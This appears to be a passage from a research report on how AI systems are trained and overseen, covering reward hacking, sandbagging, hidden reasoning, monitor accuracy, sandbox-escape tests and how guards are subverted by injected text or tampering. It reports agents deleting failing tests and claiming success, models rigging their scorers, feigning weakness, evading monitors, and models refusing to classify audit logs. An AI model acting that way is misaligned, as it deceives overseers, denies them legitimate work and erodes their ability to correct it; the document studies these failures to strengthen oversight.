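4. Software turns the judgments into a reward, which is a single number for each attempt.
5. A training program adjusts the model's internal settings so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.
6. The process starts again with new tasks, often many thousands of times.

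If the judge only compares attempts, the software needs a way to get from comparisons to numbers. A common method chooses rewards r_A and r_B that fit the formula

P(the judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The judge has a 50% chance of preferring A if the two rewards are equal, and a 73% chance if A's reward is one point higher. Developers can also train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings and supply the rewards.

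The principal's wishes enter this process through the rules and examples. After that, the model in training gets only the rewards. If the judge mistakes a bad answer for a good one, the bad answer gets the same reward as a good one would, so training encourages it just as much.

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a bug report in two ways. A careful answer repairs the bug and mentions a remaining doubt, and is worth 8 points to the principal. A showy answer repairs only the most visible part of the problem, declares complete success and is worth 6. The judge assesses the code correctly but adds 3 points for a confident tone, so it gives the careful answer 8 and the showy one 9. At first, the agent gives the showy answer 10% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of an answer for every point by which it beats the alternative:

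new odds of a showy answer = old odds × 2^(9 − 8)

| Rounds of training | Showy answers | Average score from the judge | Average value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 47% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 88% | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The agent serves the principal steadily worse even as the judge's scores for it rise. A developer who tracked only those scores would think the training was going well.

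The judge's bias toward confidence does harm because it is larger than the real 2-point difference in quality. If the judge added only 1 point for confidence, the showy answer would score 7 and training would get rid of it. But an agent trains on many tasks, and on some of them the real difference will be smaller than even a slight bias. Random errors matter less, because a judge that scores too high as often as too low still gives the careful answer the higher reward on average.

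A reviewer that checks finished work could also favor answers that sound confident, but each mistake would let through only one bad answer. When developers use that reviewer as a judge in training, the agent learns to sound confident, and it keeps doing so after they remove the judge.

Tallinn and Ngo describe an early case in which a person judged an AI system that was supposed to grasp a ball with a robotic claw. The person rewarded the system when it appeared to succeed, and it learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only looked as if it had grasped the ball. Automated judges have the same problem. In other experiments, after people stopped supplying new ratings to a reward model, the systems in training eventually found undesirable behaviour that still scored highly. So a judge that is accurate at first needs correcting as the system it trains learns to do new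 things.

Coding agents offer similar opportunities. In one of the sessions that Zhang examined, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. A judge that read only the final summary would have rewarded this behavior, although we can't tell from one session how the agent came to behave this way.

Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove its cause. As Tallinn and Ngo explain, a supervisor who penalises every manipulation they notice still leaves an incentive for manipulation they can't detect. OpenAI has also seen more of what it calls "metagaming", in which models reason about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. OpenAI says metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but a model has to be capable of it before it can deliberately get around a safeguard.

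### A penalty on written reasoning

Rewards can also damage the evidence that other guards use. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

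If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A guard that searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have recorded a decrease while the total was rising.

The penalty could have this effect because the model could avoid it either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the judge the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But the analysis covered a small run that was not part of any production model, so it cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

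OpenAI researchers had reported the same danger in 2025, finding that strong training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Google cites its accident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who follow this rule resist the temptation to train against the monitor so that it stays useful afterwards.

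Even if no one penalises a model's written reasoning, it may not stay informative, because a model that needs to write less down gives a guard less to read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

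### How far trained values carry over

A judge can assess only the situations that come up in training. Whether the system behaves well elsewhere depends on generalisation, how far the effects of training carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases.

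| Extra training | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour in situations very like the tests helped surprisingly little. Examples that gave reasons worked much better. The advice set was the most striking case because the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it. This set matched the larger set of examples with about 1/28 as much text and did better on a broader automated audit.

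An AI judge was important to this result because it edited the advice, not because it supplied rewards. Claude rewrote each piece to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the examples of good behaviour by their scores from the preference model, a program that supplied rewards in Anthropic's ordinary training. This worked even less well than the selection that had brought misconduct down to 15%. They believe the preference model was "not well calibrated" on how an AI system should behave in such situations.

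Training on near-copies of a test can also make the test useless. Such training reduced misconduct on the test dilemmas but not in separate audits, so the problem remained and was harder for the developers to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

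Other material carried over better. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

So value training can generalise, but these results come from one company's models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training tasks encouraged it. Including good reasons in the training data therefore does not make up for a judge that rewards the wrong behaviour.

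In December 2026, Lindsey was more cautious, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier successes, since Kutasov and colleagues had tried many training datasets, and the most obvious one, examples of good behaviour in similar situations, did little.

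Recent models show why it is hard to tell how much their values have changed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of tests that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

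But peralice then added a line to one test on which Fable 5.2 did cheat, saying that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws, and peralice had the impression that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

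This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may have behaved well because the added line revealed that someone was testing it, or simply because the line made clear that shortcuts were unwelcome. Either way, the low cheating rate on recognisable tests is weak evidence about what the model will do when a task doesn't look like a test and the grader is easy to fool.

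## How reliably AI systems detect misconduct by other AI systems

Researchers can measure how often a monitor is right only on runs where they already know what the agent did. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has built a collection of such runs. *MALT* (2025) describes 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. People checked 2,690 of them, including 1,014 in which the agent did nothing wrong. METR estimates that about 6% of the labels on the rest are wrong, so it tests monitors only on the transcripts that people checked.

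### Reward hacking and sandbagging

MALT mostly covers two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. The shortcuts Google's model took were reward hacking. In one MALT case, METR asked an agent to speed up a program that trains a model. The agent skipped the training and submitted the original model as the result.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. For instance, a model might do it to hide a dangerous skill if it expects people to restrict models that have that skill. One agent in MALT planned to act confused and make some reasoning errors so that it would pass for a weaker model.

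METR found 103 examples of reward hacking in ordinary runs, mostly by looking for odd scores and telltale words. It also looked for sandbagging but found none, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit out the mentions. For example, the second model changed "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

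In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Anyone who upgrades a guard to a newer model could find that the new one refuses to do the job.

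An auditor of this kind rates how suspicious each transcript looks and flags those that reach a threshold. To compare auditors fairly, the researchers set each auditor's threshold so that it flags 5% of the runs without misconduct, then count how many of the runs with misconduct it catches.

| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the examples | Ordinary runs | Runs in which METR told a model to sandbag |
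| Share caught by the strongest auditors in Hall and Thompson's tests | Nearly all | About 80% |
| Benefit of reading the agent's reasoning, according to METR | Little | Large |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, puts the first figure at about 98% and the second at 71–81%.

Reward hacking is easier to catch than deliberate failure because it usually leaves traces in the agent's work. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its performance so that it would always pass, and every auditor flagged this. An agent that fails on purpose may produce the same work as one that can't do the task, so the auditor has to look for the difference in the agent's reasoning.

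Both detection rates probably overstate how well the auditors detect misconduct. MALT may have missed reward hacks with ordinary scores and no suspicious words, so the auditors faced mainly the cases that were easiest to find. With only 103 examples, each additional miss lowers the detection rate by about a percentage point. METR says that its prompted examples of sandbagging are often obvious and that some sandbagging probably leaves no sign in a transcript.

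*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder test, in which one team prepared sandbagging models and another tried but failed to reliably tell them from honest ones. Methods based only on the models' behaviour failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well. Training a sandbagger on a single correct demonstration consistently restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

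### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Misconduct is much more common in test sets than in ordinary use, so an alarm is less likely to be correct in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of misconduct, wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs, and reviews a million runs, 1,000 of which contain misconduct. It would correctly flag 980 runs and wrongly flag 49,950, so only about 2% of the flagged runs would contain misconduct.

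| | Runs | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| No misconduct | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,930 | 949,070 |

Only 980 of the 50,930 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if p is the share of runs with misconduct, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Catching every case would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because the false alarms come from the 999,000 innocent runs. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real. The share also depends heavily on how common misconduct is. If it occurred at the 2% rate that Zhang found for severe evasion of monitoring in coding sessions, about 29% of the alarms would be real. MALT cannot be used to estimate the true rate, since METR picked many of the runs for review because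 they looked odd.

A guard that blocked runs with these error rates would stop 51 harmless runs for every one that involved misconduct, and few people would keep using it. Blocking guards therefore have to use a stricter threshold and miss more misconduct, as Claude Code's reviewer does. Even at that reviewer's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that issues 100 ordinary commands has a one-in-three chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, if the errors are independent.

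If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, reviewing 50,930 alarms takes almost 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Reviewers who see 51 false alarms for every real one may also stop reading carefully, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with permission requests.

A second automated check can reduce the number of alarms that reach a person. A second auditor with the same error rates would leave about 2,500 false alarms and 960 real ones if its mistakes were unrelated to the first auditor's, but two models may well be fooled by the same things. Zhang used Claude Opus 5 as the first judge, then had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case that the agent had done nothing wrong and decide whether to overturn the verdict. This reduces false alarms in the severe cases but cannot catch misconduct that the first judge missed.

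Developers can also train an auditor to raise fewer false alarms, though the training can backfire. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), researchers at Anthropic first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to make up alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same system. They also had to include systems without problems in the training, because an auditor that always expects a problem tends to report one.

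Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to know which alarms are real, because the expected number of false ones can be subtracted:

estimated share of runs with misconduct = (share of runs flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.093% of runs, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But this works only if the researchers know the false-alarm rate, f, very precisely. If the true rate were 5.2% and they still assumed 5%, they would estimate about 0.3%, three times the correct answer. With misconduct in 10% of runs, the same mistake would barely change the estimate, giving 10.2%.

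MALT has about a thousand innocent runs that people have checked, so a measured false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 percentage points. An auditor calibrated on these runs can therefore measure common misconduct well but can't distinguish a misconduct rate of one in a thousand from zero. For rare misconduct, researchers would do better to have people check a random sample of the alarms and use it to estimate how many are real.

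### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of internal coding runs. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models, and read everything a coding agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. It reviewed sessions after they had ended, so it could alert staff but not stop an action. OpenAI said the agents sometimes tried to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging.

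Even if there were only 10 million runs, 1,000 alerts would be one per 10,000 runs, so the monitor's false-alarm rate at that level of severity can be at most about 0.01%. OpenAI's staff could handle the alerts because this rate is 500 times lower than in Hall and Thompson's tests.

The number of alerts is almost no help in estimating how much misconduct the monitor missed. Suppose that 900 of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts were real. That would be consistent with a monitor that caught 90% of 1,000 cases and missed 100, or with one that caught 9% of 10,000 cases and missed 9,100.

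OpenAI did have one way to check for cases the monitor missed, which was to compare its flags with employees' independent reports. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported, which is good evidence that it catches the sort of misconduct people notice. But employees are likely to overlook the subtle cases that a monitor would also find hardest, and there is no record of the cases that both overlook.

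Reading a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm would help show how much misconduct the monitor misses, but ruling out rare misconduct takes a very large sample. If people read 1,000 such runs and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that the monitor had missed misconduct in fewer than 0.3% of them overall. Across 10 million such runs, that could still mean almost 30,000 missed cases.

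Testing the monitor on runs known to contain misconduct is more efficient. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system with several layers. The company audits current traffic and also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests can measure a detection rate, but only for kinds of misconduct that have already happened or that the testers thought of.

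A monitor also misses everything in the runs it doesn't read. OpenAI said in March that its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. In July, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitor, had it been running, would have caught the first signs and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore want outside evaluators to check separately whether a developer's monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether they can be trusted.

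### A guard that advises a person

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that looks for manipulation in conversation, whereas the auditors described so far looked for misconduct in an agent's work. The guard, called a "warden", is a language model that follows a person's chat with an AI assistant and can privately warn the person. It cannot block the assistant's messages or read the assistant's hidden reasoning.

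In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. In the other two it was honest. Some participants had the warden for all four decisions, and the others never had it. The assistant ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

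Without a warden, the manipulative assistant got its way 65.4% of the time. With one, it succeeded 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | Fall in the manipulator's success rate | What happened with honest assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | 45 points | The warden made some users more worried about the worst case and treated good advice as suspicious |
| What files a coding agent may access | 39 points | Users often offered a few specific files instead of a whole folder |
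| Which strategy to present to a board | 38 points | Users chose the better option more often |
| Whom to hire | 19 points (not statistically significant) | The warden mistook a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering |

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which another language model took the person's place, and the warden cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%.

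In the human study, honest assistants were 8.6 percentage points less successful when a warden was present. This cost looks small next to the 35-point benefit, but half of the assistants in the study were manipulative. If q is the share of assistants that are manipulative in real life, and every bad decision counts the same, the warden does more good than harm when

35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 20%. If only one assistant in a hundred were manipulative, the warden would spoil about 24 good decisions for every one it rescued.

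That comparison somewhat understates the warden's value. It counts giving a coding agent three files instead of a folder as a failure for the honest assistant, though that may be the wiser choice. Being manipulated can also do far more harm than ignoring good advice. If it did ten times as much harm, the warden would be worthwhile once about 2.4% of assistants were manipulative. A sensible use would be to switch it on for high-stakes decisions or when the assistant's owner has something to sell.

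People rated their trust in the warden 3.9 out of 5. That trust is useful when the warden is right, but it also helps explain how a mistaken warning could discourage them from following good advice.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

The warden worked without access to the assistant's private reasoning, but auditors rely on a model's reasoning to detect sandbagging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found more generally that monitors do better when they read a model's chain of thought than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

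Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. Reasoning can help a guard detect misconduct without being faithful. For example, an agent might write "the tests won't pass, so I'll delete them" after some inner process had already made the decision. The sentence would be a poor account of the cause but would still reveal the misconduct. Conversely, a faithful account of very technical work may be too hard for the guard to judge.

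*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both kinds of mismatch. In the first experiment, models looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, one model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote was connected to how it reached its answer.

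A jury of three OpenAI models then assessed the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury was right 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, a model invented a memory error that could not occur. The jury unanimously accepted this explanation, but two human reviewers rejected it.

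In the second experiment, the researchers added hints that appealed to an authority and looked at whether models changed their answers. A monitor correctly identified the changed answers, but seven different analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor was successful even though nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. (A simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may not have helped.)

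A developer who wants to know whether an overseer works has to test it on cases where it is already known whether misconduct occurred. Evidence that the overseen model's reasoning is faithful isn't a substitute. Faithfulness matters more when the overseer finds nothing, because reasoning that leaves out the model's real motives will look innocent even if the model has misbehaved.

### How the evidence may erode

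These detection rates are for current models and may fall for future ones, even if the overseers don't change. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that oversight depends on features of today's systems that developers did not have to produce and that further development may remove.

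Taylor and colleagues call readable reasoning the most informative signal available to a monitor. Monitors may have less of it to read if models write down less of their reasoning, or if developers adopt designs that reason entirely in internal numbers. Today's agents also mostly keep notes and communicate in text, but future ones might store memories in a form that nobody can read directly.

The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Monitoring actions alone would still provide a minimum level of protection, because some harmful actions are obvious even without seeing the agent's reasoning. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for the lost oversight.

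These are forecasts, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed about some of the most important ones, including whether designs with hidden reasoning will become dominant and whether monitoring and controlling AI systems' actions will be enough to prevent harm. It also says that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. But developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

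By December 2026, the institute had measurements as well. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), its researchers report that many of these features are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives details of three tests:

- **Unwritten reasoning.** Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems worth about 6 minutes.
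- **Control over what they write.** Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Evading a monitor that sees only actions.** When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to leave the most weakly protected of several simulated sandboxes, it got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

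In the last test, the model refused to try to escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps. Still, the test suggests that the minimum protection provided by monitoring actions is falling while reasoning is becoming less informative.

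The second test also measured what models can do when instructed, and the AI Security Institute has no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. In its December primer on monitorability, the institute says that many monitoring techniques are new, and that how well they work and where they fail are poorly understood.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly found that models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. Both trends are by-products of making models more capable. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up, although it calls its two measures imperfect.

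Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for. All three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor became easier to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. The training also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been damaged.

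These were research models with known defects. The method also has an obvious gap, because a model's reasoning can be a very good guide to what it is about to do without revealing why. That would be enough to catch an agent about to delete a database, but a sandbagging agent could write out its wrong answer in full without mentioning that it knew the right one.

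## The difference between a guard that errs and a guard that is subverted

A guard that lets a harmful command through may have misjudged it, or someone may have interfered with the guard. The harm is the same, but a measured error rate reliably predicts only how often the guard will make mistakes. If dangerous commands arise by accident, a guard that misses 1% of them will stop about 99 in 100. But someone who discovers a command it misses can use that command every time.

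*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the same gap in the computers of the time. Accidental leaks between users seemed rarer than with paper documents, and officials could tolerate them because whoever saw the wrong file usually meant no harm. But the computers had almost no defence against a user who deliberately tried to break their controls.

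### What counts as subversion

In *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, Emory Anderson, Irvine and Schell quote Myers's 1980 definition of subversion as "the covert and methodical undermining of internal and external controls". Myers distinguished subversion from accidents and from penetration, in which an attacker exploits an existing flaw. A subverter creates the flaw, at any stage from design to maintenance.

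This is too narrow for guards built from language models. Someone who exploits an existing weakness in a guard's judgment can do as much harm as someone who planted it. A training process can also undermine a guard without anyone planning it, as when an agent learns that its judge rewards confident answers. A broader definition covers these cases. Subversion has occurred if all three of these are true:

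1. The guard's verdicts, or their results, no longer serve the principal's purpose.
2. The cause is a change to the guard or to something it depends on, and the change came about because of its effect on the guard.
3. The principal did not knowingly approve that effect.

Either a deliberate plan or training can meet the second condition. A person may alter a file to mislead the guard, or a training program may reinforce a habit because misleading the guard brings more reward. A useful test is whether the change would still have happened if it had not affected the guard.

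| | Example | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The reviewer mistakes a shared branch for a private one | Nobody changed anything |
| Wear | Newer models write down less of their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read | This would have happened without the monitor |
| Correction | The owner adds a server to the reviewer's trusted list | The principal approved the effect |
| Subversion | An outsider plants text that leads the reviewer to approve a deletion | The outsider planted it for its effect on the reviewer, without approval |

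Under this definition, Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning subverted a guard, because the penalty led the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts and Google had not approved that effect. Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, instead sort faults by whether someone meant to cause harm, and would count the accident as nonmalicious. Their approach is better for assigning blame, but for protecting a guard it matters more that something was pushing against it, because that pressure will continue until someone removes it.

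Correcting a guard's ordinary mistakes also leaves an attacker less to exploit, because an attack from outside usually needs an existing weakness to succeed, as Avizienis et al. point out.

### Where a guard can be subverted

| Point of subversion | How the guard fails | Property that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence it receives | It judges soundly, but from false or incomplete facts | Authenticity: neither the guarded system nor outsiders can alter the evidence |
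| Its judgment | It has the facts, but something leads it to the wrong verdict | Robustness: the verdict depends on the facts and not on how someone presents them |
| Its program and instructions | It applies a rule that its principal did not set | Integrity: only the principal can change them, and every change is visible |
| The people or systems that act on its reports | Its verdict is right but has no effect | Assured response: every report arrives and leads to an action or a recorded decision not to act |

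In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. With permission checks switched off, two of the three could rewrite the record of their own session, which an auditor might later rely on. They recommend keeping a log outside the agent, where software can add entries but not alter existing ones.

A second source of evidence also helps, but only if the system consults it. In the same tests, a wrong date in a note did not change the agents' decisions in any of 30 runs, because they checked the computer's clock. But when a tool gave them the wrong time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. These tests used agents, but a guard that enforces a deadline needs a reliable clock just as much.

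Judgment is harder to protect because a guard has to read something about the action it is judging. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex both read the text of the agent's command, and Codex's also reads the agent's justification. Li and colleagues infer from this design that such text could make a reviewer approve a harmful action, but they did not look for text that does so and have no measured failure.

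The program and instructions are ordinary files, so ordinary file protection works if someone applies it. With permission checks off, all three agents could edit their own settings, although the tests did not show that the products then used the altered settings. For a guard that runs on someone else's server, *Sable* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without revealing them. The server then proves that

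output = F(weights, input, random seed)

where F is the model's computation. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, so a principal could confirm that nobody had swapped the guard for another model. It would not show that the guard's verdict was right. Such proofs have also been slow. One earlier system took up to fifteen minutes per answer for models with as many as 13 billion parameters, far too long for a reviewer that has to approve each command.

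Even a correct verdict has to reach whoever acts on it. Codex's reviewer stored its verdict in a file that the agent could write to. Staff may also ignore a real alarm after fifty false ones. That is an error unless someone set off the false alarms to make them ignore the real one, in which case the oversight was subverted.

### Anderson's three requirements

James Anderson's 1972 study also set a standard for guards inside a computer. He called such a guard a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user it is running for has permission. Anderson required that the mechanism be

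1. always invoked, with no exceptions, even for the operating system;
2. protected from tampering;
3. small enough to analyse and test completely, by which he meant that someone must be able to prove it correct.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government standard, still includes all three. The first keeps attackers from bypassing the monitor, the second keeps them from changing how it works, and the third helps engineers find its flaws before attackers do.

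A large neural network can meet the first requirement, which depends on the guard's surroundings and not on what the guard is made of. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that the check is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where all of an agent's inputs and outputs pass. Many products don't meet this requirement. Li and colleagues found that checks often belonged to individual tools, so an action that one tool refused could still go through another. A guard also has to be switched on, and OpenAI's monitor was off during the Hugging Face incident.

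A neural network can meet the second requirement only in part. Engineers can block the agent's access to the network's weights and instructions. But a conventional reference monitor reads a request in a fixed format, such as "program A wants to write to file B", while a language model reads free text, and any of that text may affect its verdict. The guard's behaviour can therefore change without anyone altering its files. Li and colleagues compared eleven kinds of defence with Anderson's requirements. Rules written into an agent's own instructions met none of them. Defences enforced outside the model could meet the first two, but those whose correctness depended on a model met the third only in part.

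No large neural network currently meets the third requirement. Anderson considered operating systems of about 100,000 instructions already too big to validate, and large language models have billions of parameters. Testing every input is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token inputs, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10^33 years.

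A proof could avoid this by reasoning about the network's structure instead of trying each input. But in tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), software verification tools solved fewer than a tenth of the problems involving whole networks. Better tools may raise that share, but they will still need a precise statement to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it can be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. For example, "blocks every harmful command" is too imprecise to prove until someone defines harm.

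The practical solution is to put a small conventional program around the neural network. The network gives a verdict on each action, and the program prevents any action from running without one. Engineers can build that program to meet all three of Anderson's requirements. This guarantees that the guard checks every action and that its refusals take effect, but not that the network's verdicts are correct.

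### The guarded system as a target

An attacker may target the system a guard watches instead of the guard itself. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assumes, as is standard in computer security, that the attacker can influence an agent's instructions and data but cannot bypass, disable or rewrite the monitor. Under that assumption, a perfect monitor guarantees that the agent obeys the rules, but the agent may no longer serve its user.

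Outsiders can influence an agent through its training data or through the material it reads while it works. According to Li and colleagues, a coding agent's instructions, the user's request and the contents of files all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart. Even a source that looks private may be open to outsiders. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone and so can't count as a trusted source.

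Suppose a company's agent chooses between two approved suppliers, and something it has read biases it toward the worse one. The guard checks that the supplier is approved, the price is within the limit and the payment goes to the right account. Every check passes, and the company still gets a bad deal. A guard that compares actions with the user's request, as Claude Code's reviewer does, would stop a payment the user didn't ask for. It would not notice this biased choice, because the user asked the agent to choose.

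Finding the bias takes comparisons, as with the bank's loan decisions. These comparisons are harder to make if the influence came through training, because there may be no suspect material to remove and no earlier, unbiased behaviour to compare with.

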